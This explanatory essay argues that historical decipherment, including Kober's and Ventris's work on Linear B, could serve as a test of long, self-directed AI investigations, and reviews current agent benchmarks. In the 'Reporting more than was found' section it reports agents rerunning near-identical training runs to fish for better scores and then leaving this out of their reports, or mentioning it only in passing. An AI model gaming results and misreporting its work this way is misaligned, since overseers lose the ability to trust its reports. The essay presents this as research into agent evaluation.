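# Historical decipherment as a test of long, self-directed investigation by AI

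## What is a decipherment, and why might it test a long investigation?

Decipherment is the work of finding out how to read an unknown script or a secret text. Its most famous successes are with ancient scripts that nobody could read any more. Jean-François Champollion and others read Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s, Henry Rawlinson and others read Babylonian cuneiform in the 1850s, and Michael Ventris and John Chadwick read Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece and Crete, in 1952–53. Codebreakers work on secret texts, recovering deliberately hidden messages without the key. Both kinds of work have often taken years, with much of the effort spent on ideas that failed, yet other people could often check the final reading. Decipherment might therefore test whether an AI system can run a long investigation by itself without losing track of it, an ability that is hard to measure.

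### Scripts, languages and secrets

A script is a set of signs and a language is what the signs record, and the two can come apart. The Roman alphabet serves many languages, while Greek has passed through three scripts. In 1975 Ignace Gelb and Robert Whiting sorted decipherments by what the investigator knows at the start. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, still use their scheme:

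| Script | Language | Example | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Linear B today | Transcription |
| Unknown | Known | Ugaritic, before 1930 | Finding the sound of each sign |
| Known | Unknown | Linear A, from Bronze Age Crete | Reconstructing the language |
| Unknown | Unknown | The Phaistos Disk, a single clay disc from Crete | Both |

Scholars have deciphered several unknown scripts that recorded known languages. A known script with an unknown language is harder. Scholars could work out Sumerian and Hittite because many texts survived in Akkadian, which used the same script. Etruscan shows that scholars can read a script without understanding the language, since they know the sound of every letter but have barely reconstructed the grammar. Ferrara and Tamburini call the task near-impossible when both script and language are unknown, and they rule it out for the Phaistos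 Disk, which has fewer than 250 signs in all.

Braović, Krstinić and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. They also depend on hindsight. In *The lonely life of a glyph-breaker*, the linguist Francesco Perono Cacciafoco (2025) describes Linear B before its decipherment as an unknown script for an unknown language. Other classifications put it with the known languages, because the language turned out to be Greek. Both are defensible, but only the first describes the problem Ventris faced, since an investigator does not know at the start which row of the table a problem belongs in.

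A secret cipher usually hides a language that people still understand, which helps the codebreaker, but its author wanted outsiders to fail. Historical cipher clerks ran words together, gave common letters several alternative symbols and scattered meaningless symbols through the text. The scribes of lost scripts had no such aim, and those who wrote Linear B even marked the breaks between words with a small stroke. However, a codebreaker can normally assume that a message exists, whereas nobody has established that the signs of the Indus Valley civilisation record a language. Readers of the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book of the fifteenth century, disagree about which kind of problem it is. Ferrara and Tamburini list it among scripts whose language is unknown, while a reader commenting on Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026) calls it a cryptogram that probably contains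 no language.

### The vocabulary, in three lines of cipher

Suppose someone intercepts three notes:

```
RXXK QFFQ QK FJJF
QFFQ CQG KCX RQW
LZDF KCX RQW
```

The *cipher* is the rule used to write them, which is to replace each letter of the readable message, the *plaintext*, with another letter, the same one every time. The *key* is the table of replacements, and the *ciphertext* is the garbled result. Other ciphers keep the letters but change their order. The three notes make up the *corpus*, which is all the surviving text, 37 letters in total. The *sign list*, the inventory of distinct signs, has twelve entries.

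One way to solve the cipher is to use a *crib*, a word that the investigator guesses is in the hidden text. Say the sender has a friend called Anna. Two groups in the first note have the right shape, with matching outer letters around a matching pair: FJJF and QFFQ. If FJJF is ANNA, then F stands for A and J for N, and QFFQ has to be an English word with a double A in the middle and the same letter at both ends. NAAN has that shape, but J already stands for N, and MA'AM makes nonsense of the other words. If QFFQ is ANNA instead, FJJF begins and ends with N, which suggests NOON. QK begins with A and is probably AT, which makes THE a good guess for KCX. Soon the notes read MEET ANNA AT NOON, ANNA HAS THE MAP, BURN THE MAP.

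The end of that solution is less certain than it looks. The cipher letters L, Z and D occur only in the first word of the last note, so RUIN THE MAP fits as well as BURN THE MAP. HAS and HAD also fit equally well. Only more ciphertext would settle these readings. The amount needed to single out one key is called the unicity distance.

A *code*, unlike a cipher, replaces whole words or names. Real keys often mixed the two. *Learning and Experiencing Cryptography with CrypTool and SageMath* (Esslinger, 2024) reproduces a key from Flanders, dated 1596, that shifts the alphabet by eleven places and adds a list of about a hundred special terms. In that list, the letter A stands for the Queen of England.

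A *syllabary* is a script whose signs mostly stand for syllables such as *ka* or *ti*. It might spell Anna with two signs, *a* and *na*, and the telltale pattern would disappear. The number of distinct signs helps to identify the kind of script. Braović and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that alphabets have at most 36 signs and pure syllabaries between 40 and 90, while scripts with hundreds or thousands of signs use many of them for whole words. Ferrara and Tamburini think syllabaries can have many more signs than that, so the count is only a clue.

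Compiling a list of signs is trivial when the text is typed. When it is handwritten or inscribed on clay, the list can take decades, because someone has to decide whether two similar shapes are different signs or variants of one, like G and g. Long Now's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* describes this problem in Cypro-Minoan, a script of Bronze Age Cyprus with about two hundred surviving inscriptions. Scholars had attributed the great variety of its signs to three distinct forms of the language. The epigrapher Miguel Valério suspected that many of the signs were variants, and worked with the computational linguist Michele Corazza on a neural network that grouped them by shape and context. Valério now believes that the script has about 60 signs. It remains undeciphered, but any sign counts based on a wrong list will also be wrong.

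### What makes an investigation long and self-directed

Ferrara and Tamburini divide a decipherment without bilingual texts into six steps. The investigator draws up the sign list, studies where each sign tends to appear in a word, looks for grammatical endings, considers the objects and places that the inscriptions come from, compares related scripts, and only then assigns sounds. They write that no decipherment is possible if any step is missing or unstable. They concede that the scheme is theoretical and that no historical case followed it exactly.

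AI researchers call work like this a *long-horizon task*, meaning one with many dependent steps, where early choices affect what is possible much later. They don't agree on how many steps count as "many". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of some 1,500 papers, define the horizon as the number of sequential decisions a task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rejects any fixed number and uses a different criterion: whether the outcome depends on retaining information, respecting dependencies or recovering from trouble. That criterion fits decipherment better, because repeated failures can make a short problem long without making it any deeper.

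Small errors matter in such work because they compound, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) emphasises. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that nobody goes back to repair a mistake. Decipherers do go back, and Perono Cacciafoco describes years of negative results and fresh starts as normal. So the ability to recover from mistakes probably matters more than a low error rate.

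An *agent* here is a language model that acts in many steps with tools such as code, files and search. The *harness* is the software that runs the model in a loop and stores its notes. Chen and colleagues stress that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so any score on a long task measures the model and harness together.

*Keeping the thread* means holding to the goal, remembering what one has established or ruled out, and revising one's beliefs when the evidence changes. Chen and colleagues call a similar idea "coherence", which they define as acting consistently with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Revision is a separate requirement because an agent that insisted FJJF stood for ANNA through fifty more notes would be consistent and remember everything, but would never read a line. Even a model that can take in a very long text at once may still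 fail to notice that today's guess relies on something it ruled out last week.

*Self-directed* means that the investigator also chooses the sub-problems, the methods and when to stop. In most computational work on ciphers, a person makes those choices in advance by supplying a clean transcription and naming the language and type of cipher, and the program then searches for the key. By contrast, in 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI asked an agent simply to pick an unsolved cipher and solve it. People often overlook the choice of when to stop. The anthropologist Marc Zender, quoted on Language Log, lists five conditions for reading a lost script: knowing what type of script it is, enough text, a known or reconstructible language, knowledge of the culture, and some constraint such as a bilingual inscription. A good investigator working on the Phaistos Disk would conclude that the evidence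 cannot support a reading, and say so.

### The case for decipherment as a test, and the case against

Decipherment has five features that make it a good test of long investigation. The first is a fixed body of evidence. A tester can freeze the corpus, give the same files to every agent and repeat the run, which is hardly possible when an investigation depends on new experiments or a changing internet.

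Feedback also comes late. A programmer can see an error message within seconds of running the code, but a decipherer may work on the sign list and the grammar for months before any sound value is in place to confirm or refute them. In the meantime there are many plausible false leads. Before Champollion, many scholars took the hieroglyphs for pictures of ideas, and according to Long Now, Ventris had to break with the view that Linear B recorded Etruscan. Library catalogues can mislead too. George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo spent over a year on more than fifty enciphered letters that the French National Library had filed among Italian papers, but the letters were in French and written by Mary Stuart, Queen of Scots.

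Some decipherers left dated records of how they worked, in letters, notes and interim publications. A tester can use these to learn when a scholar adopted a wrong idea, what evidence contradicted it and how long the scholar took to drop it, and can then compare an agent's record with that history. Few long tasks come with a human comparison of this kind. The comparison matters because, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) argues, scores based on outcomes measure whether an agent succeeded but not how or why.

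Finally, there is often a way to check the answer. Andrew Robinson writes in *Lost languages* that the most useful criterion is that a decipherment should produce consistent readings from new samples of the script, preferably when other people apply it. For Gelb, in *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, the test is whether the values assigned to the signs yield real words and grammar in the assumed language. Such a check is not always available, since decipherment comes in degrees. Robinson reports that most scholars think as much as 85% of the Maya inscriptions can be meaningfully read, though many individual glyphs are still in dispute.

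Decipherment also has drawbacks as a test. There have been only about thirty accepted decipherments of scripts since the late seventeenth century, and Ferrara and Tamburini remark that each undeciphered script is undeciphered in its own way, so success on one may predict little about the next. Ciphers are more plentiful, and a tester can invent new ones, but there are no past human attempts on an invented cipher to compare with an AI's. The answers to the great cases are also famous, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes the fact that Linear B records Greek. This is a form of what testers call contamination.

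Another objection is that a decipherment can depend on special knowledge. Champollion had studied Coptic, the late form of Egyptian that survives in church liturgy, and Perono Cacciafoco judges that he could not have proceeded without it. An agent might therefore reason well but fail because it doesn't know a particular language, or succeed with little investigation because it knows so many. This seems the most serious objection, because a score would partly reflect which languages the agent knows, and adding more problems would not fix that.

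Historical decipherment is therefore a model for evaluation, not an established benchmark. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) lists systematic reasoning about undeciphered scripts among the tasks that reasoning models have not yet addressed, apart from one partial attempt. The AI work in the field's conference volume, Desenclos and Pierrot's *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026), includes transcribing manuscripts, decrypting them and trying GPT on enciphered postcards. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests agents on breaking ciphers, but the ciphers are modern and the agents attack their published source code.

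*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar test. It gives agents 40 original picture puzzles without stating the rule behind them. Agents work offline for an hour on each puzzle, with no feedback on whether they are on the right track. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort, solved 26.7%. On ten of the puzzles, a hint that stated the rule raised the success of three models from 12.2% to 51.1%, so finding the rule was harder for them than applying it. Most wrong answers came from agents that had found a rule for some of the examples and did not test it on the rest. A codebreaker would make the same mistake by reading FJJF as ANNA without checking the neighbouring word. But these puzzles are invented and guaranteed to have a solution, and an hour is too short to show whether an agent would remember weeks later why it had given up an idea.

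## How do AI agents lose the thread, and what do present tests catch?

An agent working for a week can fail in ways that an hour-long puzzle doesn't reveal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines by themselves, but the experts who had set the questions rejected both results. The agents did the engineering well but chose experiments and interpreted the results poorly.

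Long runs fail in at least seven ways:

| Failure | What it would look like in a decipherment |
|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Two variants of one sign enter the sign list as separate signs, and every later count is wrong |
| Forgotten findings | The agent gives a sign a value that it ruled out last week |
| Repeated dead ends | It tries Etruscan again, with no new evidence |
| Drift from the goal | It sets out to read the text and delivers a very tidy catalogue of signs |
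| Clinging to an early guess | FJJF stays ANNA, and the agent explains away each word that doesn't fit |
| Stopping too soon | It drops the right language after one bad test, or calls the text unreadable with most of its budget unspent |
| Reporting more than it found | Five readable words become a decipherment |

Two of these failures trade off against each other. An agent that abandons ideas more readily will keep fewer wrong guesses but also discard more right ones, so telling it to backtrack more often is not enough by itself.

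### The arithmetic of compounding

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. This gives the earlier figure of 37% for 100 steps at *p* = 0.99. The chance falls to one half when 0.99ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. The same agent can manage only 22 steps if it has to succeed four times in five, and only one step if it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

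Real agents do better than this when they repair their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine in ten errors before building on them, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% per step. Its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and it can go 693 steps instead of 69 before its chance of success falls to 50%. Repair seems to account for much of the recent progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can finish mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

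Statistical evidence also counts against the simple formula. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, a model that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of thirty-minute ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes. It rises much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours than between 3 and 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases.

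Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because their errors are not independent. A language model reads its earlier output before it takes the next step, so a false statement in its notes looks like an established fact. This is especially dangerous in a cipher, where consistent misreadings may look like confirmation. If an agent wrongly decides that F stands for A, it will misread every later F in the same way.

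### What a time horizon measures

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, rather than by the number of steps. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Because horizons are measured in human time, a model with a ten-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for ten hours on any task.

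The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a 27-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would shrink to about nine hours at 80% and 24 minutes at 99%.

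The growth trend in time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* about a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the test suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for them were guesses. METR has since added longer tasks, but the human times remain a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

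The kind of task tested is a larger problem for anyone interested in decipherment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that models did much less well on the few tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff judged not to be useful in any case, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

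Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that a horizon of "27 hours" applies to every kind of work.

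### Forgetting, repeating and learning from failure

AI agents can lose track of what they have done even when they can see a full record of it. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, some of which take people more than 30 hours. The models had no notepad or other tools, but they could see the full history of the game at each of up to 500 steps. They still made false statements about it, such as which room they had dropped a matchbook in during *Zork I*. In *Wishbringer*, most of them could not get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. As the history grew longer, the models increasingly repeated old actions instead of making new plans. The best model passed 31.2% of the checkpoints without hints, and 61.4% with the official hint booklets.

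Those scores are from mid-2025, and newer models learn better from their own history. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models of early 2026 failed to improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts, with a scratchpad for recording lessons. Ou has since reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that three newer models, Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 (Carbon and Neon), became much better at a board game by playing it ten times, and were the first to do so. However, a player learns the result at the end of each game, while a decipherer works on one very long problem and may learn nothing about the result until near the end.

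Agents forget instructions as well as findings. In the six-day runs, they acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then later ignored them. Each agent had one credit for the best reviewing tool available, but only one used it. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction, in which the harness condenses older material when the model's working memory fills up, and details get lost. A software fault also forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. But the two papers were equally poor in much the same ways despite this difference, so the restarts probably don't explain the result.

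### Dropping good ideas and keeping bad ones

The six-day runs used the method that comes nearest to a long inquiry, which Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*. An agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer, and the paper's original authors grade what it produces. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

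The authors found both agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was asked to design a detector for data that has shifted away from what a model was trained on. It tried six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining days writing up the claim that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this inference "a huge leap". The agents had given up their best ideas too quickly and then held on to a weak one for days. A decipherer would make the same mistake by testing Greek against a dozen words with a faulty sign list, finding no match, and spending the rest of the month arguing that the language could not be Greek.

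The agents also had good reason to reconsider. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one available at any time, which never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. That reviewer made many of the same criticisms that the human experts made later. But it listed fatal objections next to trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again. An agent can therefore have evidence against its view and still not revise it.

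Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared itself done seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent spent its entire budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left for testing the one it chose.

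This is thin evidence for a general verdict on agents. There were only two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The researchers acknowledge that members of their core team were already sceptical of runaway AI self-improvement. They also required a paper and gave the agents no way to say "I could not answer this", which may have encouraged the grand negative claim. They disagree among themselves about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or fixation on an early idea. Stronger models have come out since, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

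An early guess can also come from training, before the agent has looked at any data. Two biology benchmarks from LatchBio show this. Both supply raw or nearly raw measurements and a scientific question, prescribe no method, and automatically mark the final answer right or wrong. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 combinations of model and harness, each run three times on 24 problems. The best combinations were each right in 8 of 72 runs, or 11.1%. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes the second benchmark, which has 21 problems. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, was right in 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4%.

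On the single-cell problems, agents often found the correct intermediate results but drew the wrong conclusion from them. When asked which immune cells were reacting to a tumour, they tended to rely on well-known marker genes instead of combining the two kinds of direct evidence in the data. On some of the spatial problems, the testers had deliberately swapped the sample labels, and agents consistently failed to notice. Wrong labels can also mislead a decipherer, as when a library has filed French letters among Italian papers.

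Diks and colleagues conclude that compounding local errors, not a lack of biological knowledge, keep the scores down. That is plausible, but they inferred it from reading and grading transcripts and did not measure an error rate per step. In many failed runs, the agent did most of the analysis properly and then chose wrongly at the end, which looks more like a failure to weigh evidence than a steady accumulation of errors.

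### Reporting more than was found

Overstatement matters more in a long run than in a short one, because people are less likely to check a summary against a week of work. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

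Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report omitted its repeats. The equivalent in codebreaking would be to run a key search from fifty random starting points and present the output with the most English words, without mentioning the other forty-nine.

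Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour. Their agents gave up attractive claims in favour of dull negative ones, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. One possible reason is that Epoch's agents had a number to beat, and so something to inflate, whereas the agents in the six-day runs had specific orders to check their subordinates' work. A decipherment also has a number that is tempting to inflate, the share of the text that the agent says it can read.

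Epoch's test also revealed a case where an agent abandoned the right method. Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, started to build that method but gave it up after several experiments went badly. The fault presumably lay in how the agent implemented or tested it. Decipherers run the same risk, because a correct sound value can look wrong while the values given to neighbouring signs are wrong.

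### One explanation, over a long time, with little feedback

These tests catch most of the seven failures somewhere. They differ in how long a run lasts and how much the agent learns along the way:

| Test | Length of one run | Feedback during the run | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Tasks of up to days of human work | Usually the output of the agent's own code | Automatic for most tasks |
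| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days | Experiments and AI reviews | Judgement of the original authors |
| Owen and Bye | 3,000 GPU-hours | Scores from training runs | Comparison with a human method |
| Diks and colleagues | Averages of 9 to 61 turns, where logged | None on the conclusion | Exact answer |
| *TextQuests* | Up to 500 steps | The game's reply at every step | Checkpoints |

The long runs give agents plenty of feedback, while tests with little feedback, such as *Visual Cipher Bench*, which stops after an hour, are short. None of these tests requires an agent to build a single explanation over many days, with almost nothing to confirm it, and then presents evidence that an early assumption was wrong. The agents that attempted real unsolved ciphers in 2026 also had little to confirm their guesses, but nobody could check their answers against a known solution.

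An agent that held the right theory from the first day by luck gets the same final score as one that started with a wrong theory, found the contradiction and rebuilt its work. Diks and colleagues considered marking the intermediate steps automatically but decided against it, because specifying the steps could give away the route to the answer. They had AI judges score the transcripts instead. Successful runs averaged 72% and failed ones 46%, but the judges' scores also varied with which model had produced the transcript, even after adjusting for the problem and the result. Unlike the dated notes of past decipherers, these scores don't show how ideas changed during an investigation.

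## How was Linear B deciphered, step by step?

Michael Ventris left dated notes of that kind on Linear B. Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in Crete in March 1900, and the first tablets were found a week later, on 30 March. Ventris read the tablets as Greek in June 1952. For most of the time between, very few people could see the texts.

### Fifty years with few texts

In 1901 Evans correctly reported that the tablets were mostly accounts of palace stores, that they ran from left to right, and that the signs probably stood for syllables. He meant to publish all the tablets, but his first volume, in 1909, dealt with an older Cretan script, and the First World War and his vast account of the palace then delayed the rest. According to Chadwick's *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958), only about 120 tablets were in print by 1935. When the Finnish scholar Johannes Sundwall published 38 more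 that he had copied in Crete, Evans considered it piracy. Evans died in 1941, and his friend John Myres finally published the Knossos edition in 1952. Chadwick doubts that faster publication would have led to a decipherment, but is certain that it would have prevented much useless speculation.

Evans also believed that the "Minoan" civilisation of Crete was not Greek and had its own language, and this affected what he would accept as evidence. One tablet showed rows of horses' heads, and in each row a smaller head without a mane followed the same two-sign word. Evans tried sound values from the Cypriot syllabary, a later script of Cyprus that scholars could already read, and got *po-lo*, which resembles *polos*, the Greek for "foal". He rejected the reading because he believed the language could not be Greek.

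The Cypriot script also seemed to provide evidence against Greek, but the comparison was misleading because Cypriot and Linear B had different spelling rules. Many Greek words end in *s*, which Cypriot scribes wrote with the sign *se*, so that sign often ends a word. Linear B has a sign of almost the same shape, but it rarely comes last.

Other people picked a language first and looked for it in the texts. F. G. Gordon chose Basque in 1931 and translated several Knossos inventories, one of which he read upside down, as elegiac poems.

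In 1939 the American archaeologist Carl Blegen opened a trial trench at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, and found an archive room. His team recovered about 600 tablets that season. War stopped the work, but the team had photographed the tablets before they were stored in the vaults of the Bank of Athens.

### Kober's triplets

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, refused to guess at sounds. In *The Minoan Scripts* (1948), she argued that nobody could decipher an unknown language in an unknown script, so the first job was to remove one of the unknowns. Only a little over 200 of some 1,800 Knossos inscriptions were in print at the time.

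Kober looked for inflection, the changes in a word's ending that mark its grammatical role. Certain nouns had different endings in different kinds of list. If we use a letter for each sign, a word might appear as ABCD in one kind of list, as ABCE in another and as ABX in a third. The change was so regular that she could predict it. These sets of three forms became known as "Kober's triplets".

The triplets also suggested which signs shared a consonant, though not which consonant it was. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* illustrates this with the Italian word for "good", masculine *buono* and feminine *buona*. A syllabary would spell them *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The last signs differ, but both begin with *n*. Someone who couldn't read either sign could still infer that they began with the same consonant.

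Kober used such inferences to arrange ten signs in a chart with five rows and two columns. Signs in the same row should share a consonant, and signs in the same column should share a vowel. She stated three assumptions: each sign stands for a consonant plus a vowel, or sometimes for just one of the two; the noun's stem ends in the consonant of the sign that changes; and all the nouns in the chart follow the same pattern of endings. Since she could prove none of these, she wrote that the chart had "no validity" yet. It would gain some validity if a larger chart, built in the same way, turned out to be consistent.

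Wheeler, in *Charting the Unknown*, compared Kober's chart with the values accepted today and found all ten signs in suitable places. Kober placed ten more signs in a private notebook, mostly in pencil, and those were much less accurate. Palaima (2017), however, in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G. F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis*, credits her with about twenty correct placements. If Wheeler's sign-by-sign check is right, Kober was good at judging which of her results were safe to publish.

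Her method required extensive filing. UT Austin (2024), which holds her archive, counts more than 200,000 notecards, although Ancient World Online's *Alice E. Kober Papers Online* (2012) gives about 188,825 items for the whole collection. Yet Davis and Bronzo write in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B* that for more than 70 years nobody could describe exactly how she had found the patterns. They worked it out from the way she transferred data from the cards to her notebooks. An AI agent could likewise save every file it produced and still leave no usable account of its reasoning.

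Kober died in May 1950, aged 43.

### Bennett's sign list and Ventris's notes

Emmett Bennett, an American who had worked on coded Japanese messages during the war, compared the handwriting on the Pylos tablets to decide which shapes were separate signs and which were variants. Kober gave him her material on 1,800 Knossos inscriptions in exchange for his on 636 fuller Pylos tablets. His edition, *The Pylos Tablets*, appeared in 1951 and gave scholars their first reliable sign list. It had about 89 signs, a number that suggests a syllabary.

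Ventris was an architect who worked on the script in his spare time. He had heard Evans lecture in 1936, when he was fourteen, and at eighteen he published an article suggesting that the language was related to Etruscan. Early in 1950 he sent a questionnaire to a dozen specialists. Ten replied, and they disagreed on nearly everything. Kober answered that the exercise was a waste of time. Ventris circulated the replies and announced that this would be his last contribution, because he had a full-time job.

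Ventris then wrote twenty *Work Notes* in two years, totalling 176 large pages, and posted copies to other scholars at his own expense. They are the best surviving example of a hypothesis record, which is a dated, written list of guesses with the evidence for each and when the investigator dropped it. Chadwick points out that nobody could accuse Ventris of tidying up the story afterwards, because other scholars already had copies of his mistakes.

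The notes draw on several kinds of evidence, including a sign's position in the word. In a script of this type, most vowels are written together with a consonant, so a sign for a plain vowel is rare inside words but common at the start of them. Sign 08 (in the numbering scholars now use) followed this pattern. A plain vowel was a simpler explanation than Evans's, which was that the sign depicted a double axe and marked religious words. Scribes' corrections also helped. One scribe wrote a man's name with sign 38 and then changed the sign to 28, which suggested that the two sounded alike.

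Inflection was the richest source of evidence, but Ventris was late to use it. Wheeler reports that in 1948 Ventris sent Kober a six-page letter arguing that the changing word endings she had identified were not inflection. By August 1951 he was compiling a list of 159 Pylos words that seemed to be inflected.

### A corner of the grid

Ventris extended Kober's chart into what everyone calls the grid, a table with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. A small part of it is enough to show how it worked. Here is one word from the Knossos tablets in three forms:

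```
08-73-30-12
08-73-30-41-36
08-73-30-41-57
```

Sign 12 gives way to 41 when the longer endings follow. By the *buono* and *buona* argument, 12 and 41 probably share a consonant, so they go in the same row. The word for "total" is 05-12 in lists of men and 05-31 in lists of women, which adds 31 to that row. Other comparisons of this sort supplied the columns. These are a few of the signs in the grid of February 1952, with Ventris's numbers for the rows and columns:

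| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant 6 | 37 | 05 | |
| Consonant 7 | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant 8 | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Consonant 9 | 73 | | |
| Consonant 10 | | 70 | |

The arrangement so far doesn't depend on any particular sound. In Work Note 20, Ventris guessed the sounds of three signs. He took sign 08 to be *a*, because it begins so many words. Sign 06 looks like Cypriot *na*, so row 8 should be *n* and column 5 should be *a*. Sign 37 looks like Cypriot *ti*, which makes row 6 *t* and column 1 *i*. Sign 30, where row 8 meets column 1, must then be *ni*.

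Ventris also guessed at the meaning of the words in Kober's triplets. They were not personal names, yet they headed lists of all sorts of goods, often in a fixed order. He supposed that they were towns, and that the longer forms were adjectives, as "Athenian" is to "Athens". Knossos had a harbour that Homer calls Amnisos. In a script with signs only for syllables that end in a vowel, the name would have to be spelled something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris looked for a word of the form *a-?-ni-?* and found only one that suited, 08-73-30-12.

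If that word is Amnisos, 73 is *mi* and 12 is *so*. Sign 12 is in row 7 and column 2, so every sign in that row must begin with *s* and every sign in that column must end in *o*. Sign 52 is therefore *no*, and another common place name, 70-52-12, reads *?o-no-so*. This is almost certainly Knossos, *ko-no-so*, which makes 70 *ko*.

Ventris then applied these values to words other than town names. Sign 05 is in the *t* row and the *o* column, so the two forms of "total" read *to-so* and *to-sa*, which match the Greek for "so much" or "so many". The words for "boy" and "girl" both begin with sign 70, and the early Greek forms that linguists had reconstructed for them, *korwos* and *korwa*, both begin with *ko*. To make the rest of those two words fit, Ventris had to assume that the scribes left out the *r*, an assumption Chadwick calls daring.

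In the grid, a wrong value for sign 12 would also have given wrong values to signs 41, 31, 52 and 05, and made the reading of every word that contained them wrong. In a 1954 lecture quoted by Palaima, Ventris called this a "chain reaction" and credited Kober with the method. The grid discouraged people from trying out sounds on single words, because each trial affected readings throughout the corpus.

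### From Etruscan to Greek

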